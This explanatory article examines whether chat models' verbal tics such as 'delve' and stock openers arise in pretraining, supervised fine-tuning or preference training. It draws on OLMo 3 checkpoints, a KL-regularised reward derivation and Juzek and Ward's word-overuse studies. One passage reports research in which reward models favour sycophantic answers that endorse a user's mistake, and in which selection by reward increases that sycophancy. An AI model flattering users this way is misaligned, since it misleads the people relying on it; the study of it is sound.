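# Do the verbal tics of chat models come from pretraining or from post-training?

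## What is a verbal tic, and when in training could a model pick one up?

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people in conversation, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. Verbal tics are the habits of wording that readers come to recognise after seeing enough of a chat model's prose. Examples include writing "delve" where most people would write "look at", opening answers with "Great question", making points in the form "it's not X, it's Y", and joining clauses with em dashes where commas would do. A chat model is trained on several very different kinds of material in turn, and it could pick up or strengthen a tic from any of them.

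### Frequency and need

A verbal tic is a word, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than people do in the same kind of text, or uses where the context does not call for it. A pattern can meet one of these criteria without meeting the other.

The frequency test compares a model's writing with human writing, and the result depends heavily on which human writing is used. *Antislop* (2025) compared 67 models with a human baseline and found "flickered" among the 120 most over-represented words for 98.5 per cent of them, and "muttered", "gaze" and "grinned" for nearly as many. These words are typical of fiction, and a model that uses them constantly in short stories may never use them when writing about tax. A fair count therefore compares stories with stories and scientific abstracts with scientific abstracts. The date of the human sample also matters, because both models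 and people change how they write. In August 2026 the blogger John Gruber quoted a finding by *The Economist* that only Claude still used more em dashes than human writers, while ChatGPT used markedly fewer than any other writer in the comparison. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research led by Hiromu Yakura at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which recorded a jump in "delve", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" in podcasts and academic YouTube talks after ChatGPT's release. If people are taking these words from machines, which is hard to prove, a recent human sample will make the models look more ordinary than an old one would.

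Counting also misleads because most tics are ordinary devices of the language. A contrast corrects a misunderstanding, a transition helps a reader follow an argument, and reassurance suits someone who has just described a bereavement. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need". *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) draws on the linguist Dell Hymes, who in 1972 distinguished whether an utterance suits its context from whether grammar allows it and how often people produce it. A word count measures only frequency. In Mandarin answers from five commercial models, Peng and colleagues classed 52.8 per cent of 307 uses of "not X, but Y" as correct but unneeded, and most of the remainder as serving a purpose in context.

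Wu and colleagues turn the two tests into two rates. For *N* answers from one model, in one language and on one kind of task, *I* is the share that contain the pattern, and *U* is the share that contain at least one use that annotators judge unnecessary or inappropriate. Suppose two models each produce a given contrast in 300 of 1,000 answers, so *I* is 0.30 for both, but annotators find an unneeded use in 160 of the first model's answers and 20 of the second's. *U* is then 0.16 for the first and 0.02 for the second. A phrase counter would rate the two models equal, and a ban on the phrase would remove it from 280 of the second model's answers where it was needed. Measuring *U* takes more work because annotators have to read every answer in context and agree on what counts as needed, which may be why most studies count phrases instead.

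### How a chat model is made

Developers of commercial chat models seldom publish their training text or the intermediate states of their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every training stage of its OLMo 3 models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). OLMo 3 can therefore stand in for the commercial models, though their training recipes differ in ways outsiders can't check.

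In pretraining, the first stage, a model reads text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. OLMo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other documents. The model learns roughly which wordings follow which contexts, so it can use a phrase that is common in some kind of document whenever it writes that kind of document. The developer's choices affect the model's phrasing even at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues raised the share of web pages on science and software, and they let the pages that a quality classifier scored highest appear up to seven times, so the model saw the phrases common on those pages up to seven times as often.

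Late pretraining, or midtraining, uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mix of data, 100 billion tokens for OLMo 3. About 57 per cent of it comes from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. These include Reddit threads that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrote as quiz questions, reasoning traces from several other models, and 1.1 billion tokens of example chat answers from Tülu 3, an earlier project of the same institute. A model could pick up another model's prose habits at this point, before assistant training begins. One of the team's trials shows how readily a model picks up surface habits. When the example chats kept the special markers that open and close a speaker's turn, the resulting model emitted those markers in its own output. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 49.43 to 0 because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. The team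 removed the markers and kept the chats. A further stage of training on long documents produces the "base model", which continues text and has not been trained as an assistant, although in OLMo 3's case the training data included many assistants' answers.

Post-training is everything after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, so it picks up phrases that recur across the examples. For OLMo 3 Instruct, the conversational version of OLMo 3, the examples cover about 2.15 million prompts. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers from GPT-4.1, so on those prompts OLMo 3 learned to sound like a particular commercial model. They also started this SFT from a sister model that had already learned to write out long chains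 of reasoning, because this gave better benchmark scores. The step from the base checkpoint to the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore includes two rounds of imitation.

Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. Raters, who may be people or other models, mark one of two answers as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the chat model then trains to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Both methods make any wording that is more common in the preferred answers more likely, even if it had nothing to do with why they were preferred. For many of OLMo 3's pairs, the team used no rater and treated the answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, as better than the answer from a tiny one,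 Qwen3 0.6B. Large models write longer answers, and models trained on these pairs became wordier as well as better. To counter this, the team discarded chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens, but it had no equivalent filter for stock phrases.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a mathematical result or running code against tests. The reward applies to the whole answer, so phrases that happen to accompany correct answers can become more common, even though the program doesn't assess style. OLMo 3's version of RLVR also includes general chat prompts. When such a prompt has no reference answer, Qwen3 32B acts as judge and gives the response a score between 0 and 1, and these scores can favor some styles of prose over others. The developers'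 own taste can also affect the final model, because they chose the last checkpoint partly by a "vibe test", which meant trying the candidates and seeing how they came across.

The wording that users see can still change after training ends, so a tic observed in a chat window is evidence about the whole service on that date. The provider may add a system prompt, standing instructions that precede the user's message, which can encourage or forbid a phrase. The provider may also change the sampling temperature *T*, which raises each candidate's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If one opener has a probability of 0.6 and its only alternative has 0.4, the first appears in 60 per cent of answers at *T* = 1 and in 98 per cent at *T* = 0.1. A lower temperature can therefore make a mild tendency almost constant without further training. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word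 Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and found that default serving settings affected the answers. Of 25 models whose reasoning mode users can switch off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, and 47 of the 105 services ignored a request for temperature 0. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi even replaced one of its models on 25 September 2026 without changing the name that customers call.

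### The published checkpoints

Much of the research on where tics come from uses two training pipelines from the Allen Institute, because anyone can download the model saved after each stage.

| After this stage | OLMo 3 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base) | Olmo-3-1025-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| SFT | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT |
| DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO |
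| Reinforcement learning | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B |

*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 and records the exact version of every file, which is sensible because repositories can change. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, a base model whose pretraining text Meta has not released, so a researcher can search Tülu 3's example answers and preference pairs for a phrase but not its pretraining text. With OLMo 3, a researcher can search the data from every stage of training. Tülu 3's example answers also went into OLMo 3's midtraining, so a tic that appears in both models may have a single source.

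OLMo 3 has the further advantage that three lines of post-training branch from the same 7B base, as *Represented but misread* (2026) describes. Instruct is for conversation, Think is for explicit reasoning, and RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with no SFT. If a habit appears in Instruct but not in RL-Zero, reinforcement learning on its own was probably not enough to produce it. The comparison is imperfect because the RL-Zero runs used different prompts and a different data mix.

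### One prompt, two models

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives the same prompts to the base and chat versions of Ministral 3 8B, a small model by the French company Mistral. When told to list three causes of World War I, the base model continued the line as if it were a post on a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers and timestamps from November 2013, and listed no causes. The chat version treats such prompts as requests and formats its replies with headings, bold type and numbered lists that the prompts don't mention.

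This makes it hard to tell whether the base model already had a tic. A base model that writes a homework page instead of an answer has little chance to open with "Great question." The homework page is also a different genre from the chat reply, with its own word frequencies, so the comparison fails the requirement that a reference match the task. At low temperature, base models also get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes phrase counts unreliable. Finally, the two models receive different input, because the university's researchers sent the base model bare text and wrapped the chat model's prompt in its usual conversation format.

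Parikh had the same difficulty with the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 checkpoints and warned that part of the apparent change between base and SFT is the model learning to answer at all. One way around this is to give the base model the question in a plain question-and-answer format and measure the probability it assigns to each candidate answer, without sampling any text. This works well for single words but is harder to apply to "it's not X, it's Y", which has no fixed wording whose probability can be measured.

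### Two common answers

Popular accounts usually attribute verbal tics to the training text, to human raters, or to both. In the first explanation, the model learns the tics from text that people wrote. In the second, raters liked them, and training the model towards the raters' approval made them frequent. A McGill University explainer on the em dash combines the two, saying that dashes are common in the training text and that training for clarity then reinforces their use. The University of New Mexico's account emphasises the raters, attributing the chat model's direct address, formatting and hedges to human approval. However, its demonstration compares only the model before and after post-training, so it cannot separate the effects of different post-training stages.

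The rater explanation has direct support. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that raters reward "rather than", and that four reward models scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than without it. All four models came from one family, and the test could not fully separate the effect of the contrast from that of the clause's content. The result establishes a pressure in favour of the construction, but not how much that pressure changed any deployed model.

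SFT fits neither answer, because the model copies text, as it did in pretraining, but somebody wrote or generated that text specifically as an example of a good answer. Anthropic's *How AI gets its character* divides training into pretraining, which builds a "document completer", and fine-tuning, which makes the assistant. A two-part division like this makes it easy to group SFT with preference training, even though nobody compares two answers during SFT. Some of OLMo 3's SFT text came from GPT-4.1, which had presumably been through preference training at OpenAI. A phrase could therefore reach OLMo 3 purely by imitation and still be frequent because of raters who had never seen an OLMo answer.

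## What would it mean to say that a tic comes from one stage of training?

If OLMo 3 copied a phrase that GPT-4.1 owed to its raters, one person could say that the tic comes from fine-tuning and another that it comes from raters, and both would have a point. "Comes from" can stand for at least four claims:

- The phrase occurs in the pretraining text.
- The base model already gives the phrase a high probability in a comparable context.
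- A later stage raises the phrase above the human rate.
- The tic would disappear if the developer changed that stage's data or reward.

### One opener, four claims

In an invented example, people on a question-and-answer forum open 1 per cent of their answers with "Great question", and the forum is part of a model's pretraining text. When the base model gets questions in the forum's format, it also uses the opener 1 per cent of the time, which is a lot for one phrase when an answer can start in thousands of ways. SFT doesn't change the rate, but preference optimisation raises it to 7 per cent. One person could blame pretraining because the base model already used the phrase as often as people do, while another could blame preference optimisation because it made the phrase seven times as common, and both would be citing true figures.

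The developer can't tell from those figures how to get rid of the tic. The raters may have liked the praise itself, in which case raters who ignored praise would have left the opener at 1 per cent. Or they may have liked friendly answers in general. The developer could then delete every comparison that contains "Great question" and still see the opener spread, because the remaining comparisons reward friendliness. The frequencies at every checkpoint could be the same in both cases. A claim about the tic is causal only if it is about what would happen under different data or a different reward, and it has to specify the change.

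That causal claim can be true of several stages at once, because removing the phrase from the pretraining text might prevent the tic, and so might changing the preferences. It can also be false of every individual stage. If the SFT examples and the preference pairs would each be enough to produce the tic, the tic would remain after removing either one.

A phrase can become more common during post-training and still be rarer than in human writing. Peng and colleagues found that the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction became more frequent at every SFT and DPO step they measured in open models. But ten of their twelve checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in the human sample. They add that only controlled retraining could establish which stage or data caused the rise.

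The base model's behaviour can also mislead in the other direction, by making pretraining look irrelevant when it isn't. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied cognitive biases, such as the influence of prior beliefs on judgements of whether an argument is valid. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data did, so pretraining had left differences that became visible only later. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can miss this. In the original OLMo models, one belief-bias score was 0.00 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after it, on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make fine-tuning look like the source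 of the bias. Verbal tics may behave differently, because instruction data can contain the phrases themselves but seldom spells out a bias.

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the effect of a training stage as the final behaviour of the actual model minus that of a model that skipped the stage but went through all the later ones. The second model usually doesn't exist, so they estimate its behaviour from records of the actual training run and check some estimates by retraining. For a text classifier, the estimated effects of three stages correlated with the retrained results at between 0.86 and 0.98. For a classifier of celebrity photographs, the correlation was 0.84 for the last stage but only 0.55 for the first. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows a stage, so estimates of the effect of pretraining may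 be unreliable. They leave open whether the method can work on large models.

### What a reward does to a phrase

For reward training, theory gives a fairly precise idea of how much a small preference can change a phrase's frequency. RLHF usually combines a reward for good answers with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is there because a model trained only for reward would do best by giving its highest-scoring answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising reward itself pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty only counteracts this pressure.

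For a given prompt, let *y* be a complete answer, *p*₀(*y*) the probability that the starting model gives it, and *p*₁(*y*) its probability after training. The reward for the answer is *r*(*y*), and β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the *p*₁ that maximises

average of *r*(*y*) under *p*₁ − β × KL(*p*₁ ‖ *p*₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved. It is the average of ln(*p*₁(*y*)/*p*₀(*y*)) over answers that the new model writes, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The best solution is

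*p*₁(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where exp means *e* raised to the power in brackets and *Z* is the sum of *p*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side *q*(*y*). The quantity to maximise then works out as β ln *Z* − β × KL(*p*₁ ‖ *q*). The first term doesn't depend on *p*₁, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when *p*₁ equals *q*.

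The result is older than chat models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov (2007) and Kappen (2005), which language model researchers later largely rediscovered. The result covers both RLHF and RLVR. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the two differ only in the source of the reward, and interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, relies on the same link between rewards and models.

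A tic belongs to many different answers, so the next step is to group them. Let *P*₀ be the starting model's total probability for answers that contain the phrase, and *P*₁ the same total after training. Suppose that every answer with the phrase has reward *c* + *D* and every answer without it has reward *c*. Summing the formula over each group gives

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × exp((*c* + *D*)/β) / *Z*  and  1 − *P*₁ = (1 − *P*₀) × exp(*c*/β) / *Z*.

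Dividing the first equation by the second removes *c* and *Z*:

*P*₁/(1 − *P*₁) = *P*₀/(1 − *P*₀) × exp(*D*/β).

A constant reward gap *D* therefore multiplies the odds of the phrase by exp(*D*/β). Answers also differ in accuracy, length and other ways, but the result still holds if those other parts of the reward have the same distribution in answers with the phrase as in answers without it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar formula for classes of answers that share a strategy for solving a problem.

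We can find *D* from the raters' choices. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* as 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))). If raters choose the version with the phrase a fraction *w* of the time, the reward gap *D* is ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)). A slight preference of 55 per cent gives *D* = ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

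With β at 0.1, exp(*D*/β) is about 7.4. An opener that appears in 1 per cent of answers has odds of 1 to 99, or 0.0101. Multiplying those odds by 7.4 gives 0.075, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of answers, as in the invented case above. Halving β to 0.05 squares the multiplier, to about 55, and the opener then appears in about 36 per cent of answers.

| Share of answers with the phrase before training | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
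|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 45% | 86% |
| 50% | 88% | 98% |

*Effect of a 55 per cent preference at the theoretical optimum.*

The raters' preference is the same in every row, but how common the phrase becomes depends heavily on how common it was beforehand. Both popular explanations can be right in one sense, because the earlier stages supply the phrase's starting share and the raters' preference multiplies its odds.

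The penalty matters just as much. Below a β of about 0.044, the opener that started at 1 per cent would appear in most answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. They calculate that at this setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as an alternative that started with the same probability. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling both leaves the result unchanged, so a value from one training run can't be used in a calculation about another without accounting for any difference in reward scale.

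### Where the formula stops being a guide

Preference training normally starts from the SFT model, not the base model. If SFT had raised the opener's probability from almost nothing to 1 per cent, preference training would multiply the odds that SFT had produced. So a phrase that raters helped to spread may have been unlikely in the base model.

The formula also describes the optimum, which actual training may not reach, because reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons and developers don't train indefinitely. A language model rarely gives a phrase a probability of exactly zero, but a phrase it would write once in a billion answers will almost certainly never come up during reinforcement learning, so it won't be rewarded. DPO can avoid this problem because its pairs may come from other models, as many of OLMo 3's did. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a penalty with the two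 models swapped, KL(*p*₀ ‖ *p*₁), known as the forward KL divergence, has a different optimum, which can give weight to answers that the starting model never produces. They note that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, may have estimated this form by accident.

Assuming a constant reward gap is a further simplification. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out the general case for sycophancy, which it treats as something an answer either does or doesn't contain, much like a phrase. (Its β is the inverse of the one used here.) When rewards vary, the multiplier becomes the average of exp(*r*/β) over the starting model's answers with the feature, divided by the same average over its answers without it. The feature can therefore spread even when it lowers the average reward. Suppose nine out of ten answers with an opener beat the plain answers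 55 per cent of the time, and the tenth, where the opener is jarring, wins only 10 per cent of the time. The average reward gap is then −0.04. At β = 10 the odds of the opener fall very slightly, but at β = 0.1 they rise to 6.7 times their old value, because training can discard the jarring answers and keep the rest.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap predicts the direction of change. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. They then generated several answers to each prompt with an instruction-tuned model and picked the highest-scoring one. Picking from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced it on the others. This supports the direction of the effect, but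 not the percentages in the table, which depend on the size of the effect.

A phrase has less room to become more common when the reward is verifiable, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities whatever the value of β, so a phrase can become more common only if it occurs more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. If a phrase appears in 10 per cent of answers, and 60 per cent of those are correct against 40 per cent of the rest, it appears in about 14 per cent of correct answers. Its frequency at the optimum can't exceed that share. This ceiling doesn't apply when a judge model scores the prose, as in OLMo 3's general chat prompts.

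### Log-odds steps

The formula suggests comparing stages by how much they change a phrase's log-odds, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). A log-odds step is the change in this number from one checkpoint to the next. An ideal reward stage adds *D*/β to the log-odds, whatever the phrase's initial probability. In the table, the rises from 1 to 7 per cent and from 50 to 88 per cent are both steps of 2.0, although the second is more than six times as large in percentage points. The steps add up to the total change in log-odds between the base and the final model.

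Rare phrases are hard to measure on this scale. When Parikh told OLMo 3.1 32B to "pick a word", "serendipity" made up 14 per cent of answers after SFT, 7 per cent after DPO and 2 per cent after reinforcement learning, so the DPO and reinforcement learning steps were roughly −0.75 and −1.3. The SFT step has no definite size, because the base model never produced the word in 199 attempts and zero has no logarithm. The base model's true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.5 per cent, so the SFT step was probably at least 2.3 and could have been much larger.

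Pooling prompts can distort the steps as well. Suppose the starting model always uses an opener on one prompt in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine. The pooled share is 1 per cent, and the ideal reward stage leaves it there because it can't raise a probability of 0 or 1. The measured step is 0 even though the raters' preference is as strong as before.

Even perfectly measured steps can't be used to work out how much of a tic each stage is responsible for, because their size depends on the order of the stages. Suppose a base model uses a phrase in 1 per cent of answers. SFT examples contain it in 10 per cent, and SFT brings any model to that rate. Preference training adds its usual 2.0 to the log-odds. If SFT comes first, its step is 2.4, and preference training then takes the phrase from 10 to 45 per cent. If preference training comes first, it takes the phrase from 1 to 7 per cent,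 and SFT then takes it to 10 per cent, a step of only 0.4.

Measuring a stage's contribution by skipping it gives a different answer again. With SFT first, the model would end at 7 per cent without SFT and at 10 per cent without preference training, instead of 45 per cent. By this measure, SFT accounts for 38 percentage points and preference training for 35, which together exceed the total rise of 44. With preference training first, skipping it would change nothing, despite its log-odds step of 2.0, because SFT would bring the phrase to 10 per cent anyway.

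## Why do chat models overuse "delve" and similar words?

In the spring of 2024, people on social media pointed out that "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced" had suddenly become common in scientific abstracts, and OpenAI acknowledged that its model overused certain words. Many people concluded that scientists were writing with ChatGPT, which would explain how the words got into the journals but not why ChatGPT used them so often. Tom Juzek, a computational linguist, and Zina Ward, both of Florida State University, have published two studies on this and now suspect that the overuse comes from the people who rate model responses during post-training.

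### Twenty-one words from PubMed

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found that about 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024 in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They worked down from the largest percentage increases, discarding words that scientific advances or world events could explain, such as "omicron", until they had kept 50. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its own summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the human originals.

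These 21 "focal words" are separate word forms, so "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" take up four places and the list covers 14 distinct words. "Delves" increased the most, from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. "Underscores" went from 4.5 to 45.2 and "intricate" from 6.2 to 44.2.

### Looking for the words in human writing

The simplest explanation would be that ChatGPT uses these words about as often as its training text did. OpenAI hasn't published that text, so Juzek and Ward counted the words in four large collections of the kind a developer might use. The table gives some of their results, in occurrences per million words.

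| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | arXiv abstracts | News and transcripts | PubMed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| realm | 10.7 | 54.5 | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 | 8.5 |
| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

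ChatGPT-3.5 used "delves" 57 times as often as the abstracts on arXiv, a repository of research papers, and the gap with the other collections is wider. Juzek and Ward write that ChatGPT's rates far exceed those in all four collections. That is true of most words on the list, but "boasts" is more common in the news collection than in ChatGPT's text, and "realm", "surpasses" and "surpassing" are more common on arXiv. For those four words, ChatGPT may just have written medical abstracts in the style of other kinds of text.

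ChatGPT could have learned "delves" from advertising, student essays or blogs, which none of the four collections represents. But people hardly ever used the word in medical abstracts, and pretraining rewards a model for matching its wording to the kind of document. So a high rate in another genre would explain how ChatGPT learned the word, but not why it used it in medical abstracts.

The overused words also changed quickly. Between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, "delves" became one-eighth as common, while "underscores" became 17 times as common. Juzek and Ward suggest that OpenAI may have intervened or that raters may have reacted against "delve", though they warn that their method could have produced some of the difference. For instance, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the summaries that they gave to GPT-4o mini.

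One popular explanation is that models pick up "delve" from the people who work on their training data, whom AI companies often hire in Africa and Asia. Juzek and Ward cite the journalist Alex Hern, writing in 2024, for the idea that the word is more common in these workers' own English, with Nigerian English as the usual example. The workers could pass it on by using it in example answers or by preferring answers that contain it. Juzek and Ward tested this idea by searching the International Corpus of English, which samples different varieties of English separately. They found no variety in which the focal words were especially common.

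This is only weak evidence against the Nigerian English hypothesis, because most of the samples contain about a million words. At the rate in the news collection, "delve" would appear about twice in a sample of that size. In a variety that used the word twice as often, it would appear about four times, and chance alone could easily produce that difference.

### Predictability before and after tuning

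Juzek and Ward had no ChatGPT checkpoints to compare, so they used Llama 2, which Meta released in both a base and a chat version. The two versions share an architecture, but only the chat version went through fine-tuning and RLHF. They gave both versions the 10,000 human abstracts and then ChatGPT's rewritten ones, and measured the average entropy per word. Entropy is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. They repeated the test on two later generations of Llama.

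| Model | Human abstracts, base → chat | ChatGPT abstracts, base → chat | Extra fall on ChatGPT's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.616 → 1.051 | 1.633 → 0.886 | 0.182 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.862 → 1.174 | 1.928 → 1.165 | 0.075 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.854 → 1.731 | 1.838 → 1.653 | 0.062 |

The chat versions predict all the text with less uncertainty, but uncertainty falls more on ChatGPT's abstracts in all three generations. Since the architecture stayed the same, Juzek and Ward conclude that it probably isn't the main cause of the overuse and that fine-tuning and RLHF may be.

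These results are weak evidence about "delve" itself, however. By Juzek and Ward's counts, the 21 focal words together make up about one in every 900 words of ChatGPT's abstracts. For these words alone to lower Llama 2's average by an extra 0.182, each occurrence would have to contribute about 165, a hundred times the average for a word. Most of the extra fall must therefore come from other features that ChatGPT's prose shares with a tuned Llama's, such as sentence structure. Juzek and Ward say they can't attribute the difference to the focal words. Low entropy also means only that a model's predictions are concentrated, and they can still be wrong.

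### Raters who disliked "delve"

Juzek and Ward then tested the rater explanation directly. They used Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, to recruit 201 people in India and showed them pairs of short abstracts describing the same paper. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote both abstracts in each pair, one with at least three of the focal words and the other with none. Juzek and Ward excluded inattentive and hasty participants, which left 607 ratings of these pairs.

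Overall, the raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the focal words, though the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.174). "Delve" seems to account for this preference. In half of the pairs, the abstract with focal words had "delve" in its opening sentence, and the raters chose the abstract without focal words about 58 per cent of the time. In the other pairs they chose it about 48 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

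Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with ChatGPT. If so, raters recruited in 2024 can't show what raters thought of the word before ChatGPT made it notorious, and only those earlier opinions could have shaped ChatGPT-3.5. The abstracts were also flawed, because ChatGPT had to include words like "surpasses" even when nothing in the paper surpassed anything. A rater could therefore have disliked an abstract without disliking the word.

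### Half an abstract, two models

For their next attempt, in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) cut 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 in half and told a base model (Llama 3.2-3B Base) and its tuned version (Llama 3.2-3B Instruct) to continue each one. They used GPT-4o to remove repetitions and stray commentary from the results, which left over two million words from each model. Base models are best at continuing documents, so this design largely avoids the problem that they often fail to answer questions.

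The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model. All but one were also significantly more common in the Instruct model's continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts. These words include 28 of the 32 that earlier research had identified as overused by language models. The rates below are per million words.

| Word | Base | Instruct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
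| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% |
| theanine | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% |

The percentages are less precise than they look. In a sample of this size, 0.6 per million is about one occurrence, so the base model used "nuanced" about once, while the Instruct model used it roughly a hundred times. If the base model had used it twice, the increase would have been about 4,100 per cent. A single occurrence is compatible with a true rate five or six times as high, in which case "nuanced" became about 15 times as common instead of 84 times. The increase is real either way, but the ranking of the words depends heavily on chance, because most of the words at the top of the list have the same base rate of 0.6.

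"Theanine", an amino acid found in tea, has a different explanation, because it is a topic rather than a tic. Juzek and Ward looked into "radar" and found that several of the original abstracts were about radar, which the Instruct model kept discussing while the base model did not. A few documents can therefore push a word up the list, because their significance test counts every occurrence as separate evidence. Counting the abstracts that contain the word would reduce the problem. The comparison with human text won't reliably remove such words, because it uses the same Instruct output, and a word that is unusually frequent there will tend to look excessive against any reference.

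Some of the other increases may also reflect what the Instruct model wrote about. "Generalizability" and "reliance" rose more than thirtyfold, and both are words a writer needs when discussing a study's limitations. If the Instruct model discussed limitations more often than the base model did, it would use these words more even if its word preferences were the same.

"Underscore" is better evidence because its base rate rests on several occurrences. It also shows why the base model is a poor substitute for human writing. In Juzek and Ward's earlier counts, "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" together appeared 14.6 times per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020, more than three times the base model's rate of 4.3. So tuning made the verb 29 times as common as in the base model, but only about eight or nine times as common as in human abstracts. For this word at least, there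 is no sign that tuning inherited an excess from pretraining.

It is harder to tell which part of the tuning was responsible. Llama 3.2 Instruct went through both SFT and DPO, and the comparison measures their combined effect. Juzek and Ward attribute the increases to human feedback, in which they include DPO. They reason that no other difference between the models, including instruction tuning, is known to cause overuse. That assumption is questionable because SFT can spread a word by imitation alone. In Parikh's tests of one-word answers, SFT moved models towards the common choices more than DPO or reinforcement learning did.

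### Four thousand ratings

An experiment with raters could still show that human feedback favours such words, though not how much of the increase feedback caused. Juzek and Ward changed their method to avoid the awkward abstracts of their first attempt. They had Llama Instruct write 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords, without telling it which words to use. They scored each abstract by adding up the percentage increases of all its words and dividing by 1,000. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts for each set of keywords, and kept the 30 pairs with the largest gaps in score after matching them for length. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

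This makes the pairs more natural, but the scores then depend on the unstable percentages. One use of "nuanced" adds 8.3 points, more than the average total for a high-scoring abstract. A word that the base model happened to write once therefore strongly influenced which pairs the raters saw.

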